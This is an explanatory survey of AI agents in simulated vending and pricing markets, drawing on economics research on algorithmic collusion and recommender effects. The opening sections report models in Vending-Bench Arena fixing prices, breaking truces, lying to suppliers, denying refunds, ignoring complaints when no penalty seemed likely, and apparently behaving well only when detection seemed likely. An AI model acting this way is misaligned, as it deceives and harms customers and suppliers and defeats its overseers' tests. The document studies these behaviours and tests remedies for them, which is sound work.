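A simulation lets researchers repeat a year of trading from the same starting point, which no real shop allows. Andon Labs published its first such simulation in February 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in long, irrelevant "meltdown" loops.

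Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, puts one agent in charge of one vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. According to the prompt, the bank balance at the end of the year is the only measure of the agent's performance.

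Vending-Bench Arena adds competition. Several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail and trade with each other, but each is scored separately. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the agents have a strong incentive to fix prices and an even stronger one to undercut the agreed price.

Suppose two sellers each run a vending machine with the same drink, which costs them $1. Each day 100 customers buy from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices match. If both sellers charge $1.50, each makes a profit of $25 a day. If they agree to charge $2.50 and nobody stops buying, each makes $75. But if one secretly drops its price to $2.40, it gets all 100 customers and makes $140, while the other makes nothing.

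### Price-fixing, broken truces and refunds in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a record balance of about $8,018 when running the shop solo. Futurism reports that in the Arena it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Inc. magazine reports that the model also lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

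OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, in the Arena without such tactics. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicised the result, citing Andon Labs. Andon Labs has since written that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real.

In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models, with less price-fixing and no lies about refunds or other deception. In one case, though, the model considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it refused to collude, it seemed to be avoiding punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing.

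Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, for reasons other than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, under what it called "premium positioning", it kept charging well above rivals' prices for a can of Coke after sales had stopped.

Claude Fable 5, released in June, colluded more than Opus 4.8. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, because a larger share of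 its e-mails concerned coordination.

Fable 5's written reasoning about price-fixing was inconsistent. In one run it called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that it could present as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

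Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, notes that both of Kimi's rivals were undercutting it that week. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

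Customers fared badly with Opus 5. Its refunds over all six games came to just $8.54, while the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave back $655. Opus 5's written reasoning in one run was that it could save money by leaving customers' complaints unanswered, since it saw no obvious punishment for doing so.

Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, but TechRepublic and the trade publication Vending Times misreported that figure as its Arena result against competitors.

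The newest results, from September 2026, are mixed. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded over four Arena games, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 refused customers refunds, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

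Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was processing, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one example, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price.

Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all ended with less money in the Arena than alone:

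| Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena | Arena rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 |

Opus 5 colluded in all six of its Arena games but still lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can do well without cheating. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

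### How much weight the simulations can bear

Each result comes from very few runs. On the solo leaderboard, which averages five runs per model, Opus 5 is only $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, while Andon Labs gives error ranges of $2,094 and $1,181. This lead doesn't show that Opus 5 is the better shopkeeper. The difference in cartel counts between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is also weak evidence. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least as wide as 9 against 4 out of 12 would still appear about one time in ten, by Fisher's exact test. Opus 5 formed cartels in six games out of six, which is harder to attribute to chance, but all six games involved the same two rivals.

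The prompt is also open to criticism because it rewards only money. A real shop would want its agent to obey the law and pay valid refunds, and would probably say so. The Arena is therefore a good test of how agents behave with an incomplete objective, but it doesn't reliably predict how an agent with a careful prompt would behave. However, the prompt can't fully explain the agents' behavior, since GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude, while Opus 4.8 did in the same games.

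The obvious next experiment is to repeat the same games with an instruction that forbids price-fixing. TechRepublic reports that, in a related benchmark where models manage other models, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested. But instructions may not be enough. In Project Vend, Claudius had instructions to make money, and customers persuaded it not to follow them.

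The hardest objection to settle is that the models may recognize that the people they deal with are simulated. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Such a model might treat real customers better, or worse if it behaves well in tests because it expects to be watched. Opus 4.8's concern about being reported suggests the latter. According to TechFeed, Petersson argues that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a simulation from real business.

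Results also depend on the type of test. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Andon Labs published its results days later. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic used standard audits, while Andon Labs ran a year-long contest for money. A shop that wants to know how an agent will treat its customers needs a test that resembles its own business.

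Of the two trials, only Project Vend had real customers, but it had no competing agents, so cartels could arise only in the Arena. Neither trial compared the language model with a simple pricing rule, such as cost plus 50%, under which no customer would have received a free tungsten cube.

### What a shop could change

The Arena let agents complain to management, but the automatic reply to every complaint was that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened. Opus 5 ignored refunds because there was no apparent penalty, and the possibility of a penalty sometimes led Opus 4.8 to avoid collusion. Real enforcement might therefore change behaviour, though perhaps only where detection appears likely to the agent.

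Taking some decisions away from the agent is safer. Ordinary software could refund every customer who paid for a drink that the machine failed to deliver, without needing the agent's approval. The checkout could reject any price below cost, even if a customer had talked the agent into offering it. A person could review larger refunds and special orders, but this only works if customers cannot persuade the agent that they are the reviewer.

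Shops could also stop their pricing agents from e-mailing competitors. In the Arena, the agents fixed prices in writing, which made the cartels easy to identify. Without e-mail, they could not negotiate openly, but they could still see and react to each other's prices. Controlled experiments have found that pricing algorithms can reach high prices without exchanging messages.

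## Theory and simulation: rival pricing algorithms and high prices

Two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. If each expects the other to match a price cut, neither has much reason to cut first. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is hard to prove in real markets because rising costs can also push prices up together. Researchers have therefore mostly studied it in simulated markets, where they know the costs, the demand and the competitive price.

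### The repeated pricing game

Many of these simulations copy the market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers each offer one product, and the products are similar but not identical, like two brands of coffee. In each period, the sellers set their prices simultaneously, and each shopper then buys one of the products or neither. Each seller sees both prices and its own profit, and the next period begins under the same conditions.

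In the standard version each unit costs the seller $1, and seller 1's share of the shoppers is

s₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 2 stands for how much shoppers value the product. The 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to shoppers, who would switch between them more readily if it were smaller. The final 1 represents shoppers who buy nothing.

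At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) shows that this price satisfies p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s), which gives $1.473. The monopoly price is what one owner of both products would charge. That owner gains nothing by shifting shoppers from one product to the other, so the condition becomes p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s), and the price rises to $1.925.

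The table below gives each seller's figures with 100 shoppers per period. The middle row shows a price that Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents often settled on.

| Both sellers charge | Units sold by each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| $1.473 (competitive) | 47.1 | $22.29 |
| $1.78 | 41.4 | $32.30 |
| $1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | $33.75 |

To compare results across markets, researchers use the index

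Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index Δ is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. At a price of $1.78, Δ = (32.30 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.87. Some studies calculate the index from prices instead, which gives 0.68 here because $1.78 is 68% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The profit-based figure is higher because profit hardly changes close to the monopoly price.

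### How Q-learning agents learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent starts with no information about demand or its rival. It keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. In the baseline, there are 15 possible prices and a situation is defined by the two prices charged in the previous period, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less.

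In each period the agent does four things:

1. It finds the row for the two prices that the sellers charged last time.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest Q in that row, but sometimes picks one at random to gather information.
3. It observes its profit and the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the cell it has just used: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × the highest Q in the next row).

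The learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much next period's profit counts compared with this period's.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.78 and one agent tries $1.60. Its profit in that period rises from $32.30 to $35.53. Suppose also that the cell for this price cut held $640, but the best value in the next row is only $600, because the rival tends to respond to cuts by lowering its own price. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × (35.53 + 0.95 × 600) = $634.83. The agent's estimate for the cut falls even though the cut raised its immediate profit. After many such updates, the estimate for a price cut includes the profit lost in the price war it starts.

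In the main example, the chance that an agent sets a random price to explore is e^(−0.000004t) in period t, which falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. An agent counted as having finished learning once its strategy had not changed for 100,000 periods.

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the main example, it was 85% over 1,000 separate runs. The agents could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

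High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the agents might have failed to discover that a lower price earns more. The researchers therefore forced one trained agent to cut its price for one period, then let both agents continue as they had learned. The other agent retaliated by cutting its own price from $1.78 to about $1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. A cut to $1.60, for example, brought in an extra $3.23, but if both agents then charge $1.54, each earns $25.01, which is $7.29 less than before the cut. Prices then rose gradually, in most cases returning to the old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in over 95% of runs.

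The return to high prices matters as much as the punishment, because agents that explore will sooner or later cut prices by accident. If each of those cuts started a permanent price war, high prices could not last.

Two control experiments support this account. Agents without memory, which can't punish rivals, earned profits near the competitive level. Agents that gave little weight to future profits also priced almost competitively. At δ = 0.35, Δ was 16%, and rounding to the nearest permitted price could account for up to 12 points of that. If the high prices had come only from poor learning, they should have appeared in these cases too.

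More sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Random swings in demand reduced Δ to 70–80%. The biggest obstacle was a rival that entered and left the market at random, which brought Δ below 60% and made the punishment for price cuts milder, so the cuts were often profitable.

### Faster repricing

Sellers can also end up with high prices without punishing each other. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study sellers that differ in how often they can change their prices. Suppose one shop sets its price on Sunday for the whole week, while its rival's software responds within an hour with the price that earns the rival the most. The slower shop knows that a price cut will win few extra customers because its rival will respond so quickly. It therefore keeps its price higher, which lets the faster shop charge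 more too.

In the two-seller market above, the slower seller earns the most by charging about $1.64, and the faster seller's most profitable response is about $1.55, both above the competitive price of $1.473. The slower seller earns $23.73 instead of $22.29, and the faster one earns $29.52. Neither has learned to retaliate, and the faster seller chooses its most profitable price each time.

Brown and MacKay developed their model from real prices, which a 2021 draft of the paper reports for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. The daily one charged 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and the weekly ones charged about 30% more. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to these data and estimated that pricing technology raised average prices by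 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously. The estimate assumes that the model is correct. Retailers that reprice slowly may also differ in delivery or reputation, which could explain part of the price gap.

The effect can be larger if every seller's software responds to rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay show that simple rules that set each price as a linear function of rivals' prices can sustain even the monopoly price. The repricers in the book-price spiral also used linear rules, but those rules did not lead to a stable price.

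These results complicate the case for rate limits. In the simple two-seller model, a limit that forces both sellers to reprice at the same moment brings the price back to $1.473, but a limit on only one seller creates the difference in speed that raises prices. A shop that slows down its own agent to prevent runaway prices may therefore unintentionally weaken competition slightly.

### Are the high prices just a mistake?

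Critics argue that many of the high prices in simulations come from agents that haven't explored enough. An agent that overcharges because it misestimates demand is losing its owner money, and better software will fix the problem. But better software may make the problem worse if the agent has learned to punish rivals' price cuts.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, show how such a mistake can happen. In their model, sellers estimate demand from past sales, some without accounting for rivals' prices. In one example, a seller's sales are 2.5 − its own price + 0.4 × the rival's price, and production costs nothing. The competitive price is $1.56 and the monopoly price is $2.08.

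Suppose the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together. A seller that raises its price by 10 cents on its own loses 0.10 units of sales, but it loses only 0.06 if its rival also raises its price by 10 cents, because the rival's increase adds back 0.04 units. A seller that ignores its rival's price therefore underestimates how sensitive shoppers are to its own price. It estimates sales as 2.5 − 0.6 × price, and this statistical error leads it to a best price of 2.5 / 1.2 = $2.08, which is the monopoly price.

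Independent random price changes correct the error, because they let the seller see what happens when only its own price moves. Wu and Zeevi prove that if all sellers ignore rivals but keep experimenting, prices converge to the competitive level. If sellers cut back their experiments too quickly, prices can settle at many different levels. In three simulations with identical settings, one pair of sellers ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between.

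Constant experimentation costs revenue, but sellers can more cheaply include rivals' prices in the demand model. In Wu and Zeevi's model, a seller that does this earns more than one that doesn't, whatever the others do, and a market in which all sellers do it converges to competitive prices. A shop would therefore have a financial reason to fix this particular cause of high prices.

Other work also finds that high prices depend on the choice of algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites research in which Q-learning agents with enough random exploration did not collude, and notes little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms with each other and with copies of themselves. After ten million periods, prices were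 competitive in 25 of the 28 pairings. The main exception was UCB, a method that favours options it has tried less often. Two UCB agents kept prices close to the maximum. The products in this test were identical, so the cheaper seller won every customer, which gives sellers an unusually strong reason to undercut.

*Algorithmic Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, replies to one group of critics, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who also studied agents that learn only from the prices they actually charge. It says that the critics' agents explored mechanically instead of at random, and that agents that explore at random do learn to collude. The forced price cuts and the experiments without memory are good evidence for this, at least within their market.

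Slow learning is a more serious practical objection. With mid-range settings, the Q-learning agents needed 850,000 periods on average to finish learning, or 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also reports that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive prices much faster in the same market, though only in some runs.

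Testing for punishment can also miss harmful cases. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learning firms that lock in high prices in a way such tests may not detect. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes recent warnings against equating high algorithmic prices with collusion. Shoppers overpay in both cases, but the remedies differ. More exploration or a better demand model helps correct mistaken estimates, while countering learned punishment requires changing what the sellers gain from high prices.

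### Language models need no training period

A language model has already learned a good deal about pricing from its training text, so the objection about speed largely doesn't apply. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Garra summarises and partly repeats. They put agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market for 300 periods.

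Each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of market history and the notes it wrote in the previous period. It did not receive the demand formula and could not send messages. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts and measured prices over the last 50 periods of each run.

Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive options and stated that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned cooperation or retaliation.

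Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were substantially higher with the first, where some runs exceeded the monopoly price. The agents with the first prompt already had the information that a lower price sells more, so the second prompt added no information but seems to have changed their focus. The finding is awkward for shops because a manager could easily write the first prompt without wanting or expecting high prices.

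Fish and her co-authors found signs that the agents kept prices up to avoid a price war. The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding one, especially with the first prompt. To check whether these notes affected behaviour, the researchers went back to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and ran the market again. Prices were significantly higher.

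The evidence for actual retaliation is weaker. When one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was on average only about 1 cent lower with the first prompt and about a fifth of a cent lower with the second. Q-learning agents cut their prices by about 13%. The language models may have kept prices high mainly because they expected retaliation, with little of it taking place.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but prices were lower overall. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, only 29% ended above the competitive price. Prompt wording therefore affected prices in both models, but the claim that both prompts lead to high prices does not hold for DeepSeek-V3.1.

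Prices also depend on how a shop connects the model to its data. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups. In one, the model received the full history, including rivals' prices, and chose a single price each period. In the other, it received a summary of its own results and chose probabilities for different prices, which the software used for the next 25 periods. When agents of the first type competed with each other, they sustained high prices, even with identical products, while agents of the second type moved towards the competitive price.

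In some markets with both kinds of set-up, one agent set a very high price, the other learned to stay just below it, and the first occasionally dropped its price to win customers before returning to the maximum. Language models also kept prices up against simple undercutting rules, like those many repricers use, by setting a high price for the rule to follow. A price ceiling far above cost doesn't help much, because the agent can use the ceiling as the high price it returns to.

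### When the agents differ

Identical agents are a special case, since rival shops will often have different software, goals and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these one at a time, using the open-source reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They called an agent patient if its prompt told it to maximise profit over a long period, and myopic if its prompt told it to consider only the near future.

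| Sellers in the market | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two myopic language models | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning agent that still learns | 8% |
| Larger and smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
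| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues explain the first two differences with standard theory. A myopic agent gives little weight to future punishment, so its rival can't rely on it to keep prices high. An agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't detect or respond to undercutting. The difference in model size did not help shoppers, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed.

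With three sellers, prices ended up further above the competitive level than with two, even though more competition should make coordination harder. Coordination did take longer with three. The competitive price usually falls as sellers join a market, so part of the wider gap may come from a lower baseline.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from different companies. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, using the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, set to the least reasoning each company allows. Lee ran every market 20 times. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

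When all four sellers used the same model, Δ was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. A Δ of 79% corresponds to a common price of about $1.78, which is a third above the competitive price and a much larger increase than Keppo and colleagues found with four sellers. GPT's prices drifted above even the monopoly price, so many shoppers bought nothing and profits fell. Its Δ was therefore no higher than zero, and a check based only on profit would have missed the harm to shoppers.

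Mixing models didn't generally reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, the model that opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling.

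Gemini kept prices high but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude in mixed markets, because those two charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. An investigator who looks for the most profitable seller could therefore overlook the one that raised prices.

Keppo and colleagues' findings suggest that diversity among sellers protects shoppers, whereas Lee's suggest that using models from different AI companies isn't enough. Both can be true, because sellers with different goals, data or types of algorithm have trouble coordinating, but models from different companies may still treat high prices in much the same way. Lee's figures may be at the high end, because Lee based the prompt on the first of Fish and her co-authors' two versions, which leads to higher prices than the second.

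### Remedies tested in simulation

Garra tested three remedies in the two-seller market, with seven runs for each prompt and remedy. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was expected damages, based on an economic model of cartel enforcement. The software kept a running total of each seller's overcharges and deducted part of it from that seller's profit. The deduction grew as prices moved towards the monopoly level. The third was an extra seller that chose its prices at random around the old competitive price.

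The results for the prompt that produced high prices were:

| Remedy | Average price | Index based on price | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra random seller | $1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning reduced the overcharge from 17% above the competitive price to 7%, and damages reduced it to about 2%. The agents didn't know how the deductions worked, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed any. They saw only that high prices earned less. A fairly small penalty was enough, since the deductions took less than 5% of profits on average in the last 50 periods.

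Adding a seller lowered prices most, but partly because a third seller makes any market more competitive. It reduces the competitive price to about $1.38, and the agents ended below that, which real shops may not be able to sustain. With only seven runs and one model, all of these figures are rough. If damages had no effect, a difference as large as seven runs against three would still occur about 7% of the time by Fisher's exact test.

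*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also compares instructions with penalties. In its simulated market, two sellers choose how much of several products to supply instead of setting prices, and collusion means dividing the market so that each seller specialises in different products. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and what they call a governance graph.

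The governance graph is a public list of permitted states, penalties and ways for an offender to return to good standing. Software checks the market's results for signs of coordination, applies only the listed penalties and records each step in a log that nobody can alter. The software doesn't directly change the agents' decisions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of those with the governance graph, and average severity on the researchers' scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban made no reliable difference.

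Instructions sometimes work. Garra's warning lowered prices, and in further tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But an instruction competes with the goal of maximising profit, whereas a penalty changes which decision is most profitable. Lee and Park found in *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) that reading the agents' stated reasoning was not a sufficient check either.

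Penalties of this kind are much easier to apply in a simulation. Garra's software calculated them from the competitive and monopoly prices, which were known because the researcher had written the demand formula. A regulator doesn't know the exact competitive price of a coffee machine in a real shop and would have to estimate it from costs and sales. If the estimate were too low, the regulator would penalise honest sellers. According to *Learning to Charge More*, other researchers have proposed a statistical audit that uses the data an algorithm already collects to test whether its behaviour is plausibly non-collusive.

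A shop can, on its own, include rivals' prices in its demand estimates, test several versions of a prompt before using one, and give a language model summaries of its own results instead of rivals' full price histories. Using summaries reduced prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments, but it may conflict with including rivals' prices in demand estimates, and the shop would give up profit unless its rivals did the same.

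### How closely the simulations resemble shops

Some of the assumptions are realistic. Sellers in these markets can see each other's prices, and Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's data tools let sellers look up current and past prices of any product. Agents that compete for years to sell the same items also face the same rivals repeatedly.

Other assumptions make high prices more likely than they would be in practice. In the basic market, costs never change, stock never runs out and no new seller arrives to undercut the others. Entry is easy on a marketplace, and results from Calvano and colleagues' simulations with a random entrant and from the markets with five language models suggest that this helps shoppers. A real shop also sells thousands of products, and may cut the price of one to attract customers who then buy others.

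But some features of real markets could make matters worse. Several shops may buy pricing software from the same vendor. *Learning to Charge More* cites work by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a vendor that designs its software to maximise its own profit raises the whole industry's profits at consumers' expense. Pricing agents may also be able to exchange messages, as they can in Vending-Bench Arena.

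Human oversight may not help much either. An alarm for falling profits or a manager who approves price changes will catch an agent that sells at a loss, but may miss one that has learned to avoid price wars, because it earns more than a competitive agent and so looks like a success. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard algorithms that optimise badly, which would leave more of those that profit from high prices.

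Researchers don't yet have public data from enough shops with language-model pricing to test these predictions directly. Field data on petrol prices partly test them for older software. For now, the simulations are better evidence of what can cause high prices, and of which changes make them less likely, than of how much more shoppers actually pay.

The simulated shoppers also see and compare every offer. On a real marketplace, a recommendation agent decides which offers shoppers see first. If it favours cheaper sellers, a price cut wins more customers and high prices become harder to sustain, but if it favours sellers for other reasons, few shoppers may notice the cut.

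## Experiments on recommendation: which products sell, and at what price

Shops use sales figures to decide what to recommend next and what to keep in stock. A recommendation agent can therefore turn a product's small early lead in sales into a permanent one. The shop may then drop the product that falls behind, even though shoppers like it just as much.

### Two equally good kettles

Suppose a shop sells two equally good kettles, and shoppers left to themselves buy each one half the time. The shop recommends whichever kettle has sold more so far, and one shopper in five follows the recommendation. Of every 100 shoppers, 20 buy the leading kettle because the shop recommends it, and the other 80 split evenly, so the leading kettle sells 60 and the other sells 40. If the shop drops any kettle that sells fewer than 41, it drops the other kettle.

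If the shop picks a fifth of its recommendations at random, the second kettle appears in half of those, or a tenth of all recommendations. Two of the 20 shoppers who follow recommendations then buy it, which brings its sales to 42, and it stays in the shop.

These figures are averages, and luck matters a lot over only 100 sales. The second kettle still has about a 38% chance of accounting for fewer than 41 of them with the random recommendations, compared with 54% without. If the shop waits for 10,000 sales and applies the same 41% threshold, the chance is about 2% with the random recommendations and 98% without. Random recommendations therefore protect a product much better if the shop also waits longer before delisting.

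Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, built the model behind this example. If a share p of shoppers would choose a product unprompted and a share r follow the recommendation, the product's chance of being the next sale is

p(1 − r) + r when it leads, and p(1 − r) when it trails.

Neither product leads at the start, so the shop's first recommendation depends on chance, and a worse product can then keep its lead. If 55% of shoppers prefer the first kettle (p = 0.55) and 20% buy whichever kettle is recommended (r = 0.2), the first kettle gets 64% of sales when it leads but only 44% when it trails, so it can stay behind indefinitely. This can happen whenever p(1 − r) is below one half. With r at 0.2, a kettle that more than 62.5% of shoppers prefer will eventually take the lead even if it starts behind.

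Fleder and Hosanagar measured sales concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for most sales. With two products, the coefficient is one half minus the smaller product's share. It is 0.10 for the 60/40 split and 0.08 with random recommendations.

They also simulated larger markets with working recommendation algorithms, mainly collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers bought or liked. Some of these made sales more concentrated, because a collaborative filter can't recommend a product with hardly any sales history, however much people would like it. Giving popular products less weight did not always prevent this. But recommendations could spread sales more widely if they replaced a best-seller list, which favours popular products even more strongly.

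In 2018, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated recommenders that learn from people who have already seen recommendations. People's choices became more alike, but the products they chose did not suit them any better.

### A randomised test at a large retailer

Simulations can't establish how much this matters in a real shop, where people also search for products and take advice from friends. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017; journal version 2019) therefore uses a randomised experiment at a large North American online retailer. The experiment covered 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users, and compared shoppers who saw recommendations with similar shoppers who saw none.

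In a wide range of product categories, sales were more concentrated when shoppers saw recommendations. Recommendations based on past purchases had a larger effect than those based on product views. One likely reason is that people view far more products than they buy, so purchase records contain less information about unpopular products.

Recommendations could concentrate sales on fewer products even while individual shoppers bought a greater variety. Suppose ten people each buy two jars of jam a month, always in a flavour none of the others buys, so every flavour has 10% of sales. The shop then recommends strawberry to everybody, and the nine people who don't already buy it replace one of their jars with strawberry. Those nine now buy two flavours instead of one, but strawberry's share has risen from 10% to 55%. Lee and Hosanagar found this pattern in records of which products people bought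 together, with recommendations leading similar people to the same new products.

Niche products sold more units with recommendations, but sales of popular products grew by a larger percentage. For example, if a niche product's sales rise from 100 to 110 while a popular one's rise from 1,000 to 1,300, the niche product's share of the two falls from 9.1% to 7.8%.

This result complicates the kettle example, which assumes that the shop sells 100 kettles whatever it recommends. If recommendations increase total sales, a small supplier can lose market share and still earn more. A shop that delists products selling fewer than a fixed number of units might even keep a niche product because of its recommender, while one that allocates warehouse space by share of sales might drop the same product.

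Lee and Hosanagar's test is much stronger evidence than a comparison between people who click on recommendations and people who don't, because it was randomised. However, it covers only collaborative filters at one retailer. Earlier research that they review suggests that recommenders which compare product descriptions can spread sales more widely. These recommenders can suggest a product nobody has bought yet, so newer systems that combine this method with collaborative filtering may have a different effect.

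A test can also miss some of a recommender's effects. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* describes an experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify, which found signs that personalised recommendations changed what people streamed from parts of the app outside the experiment. A retailer that counts only purchases made directly from a recommendation could overlook similar changes in what people search for.

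### How recommendations distort demand estimates

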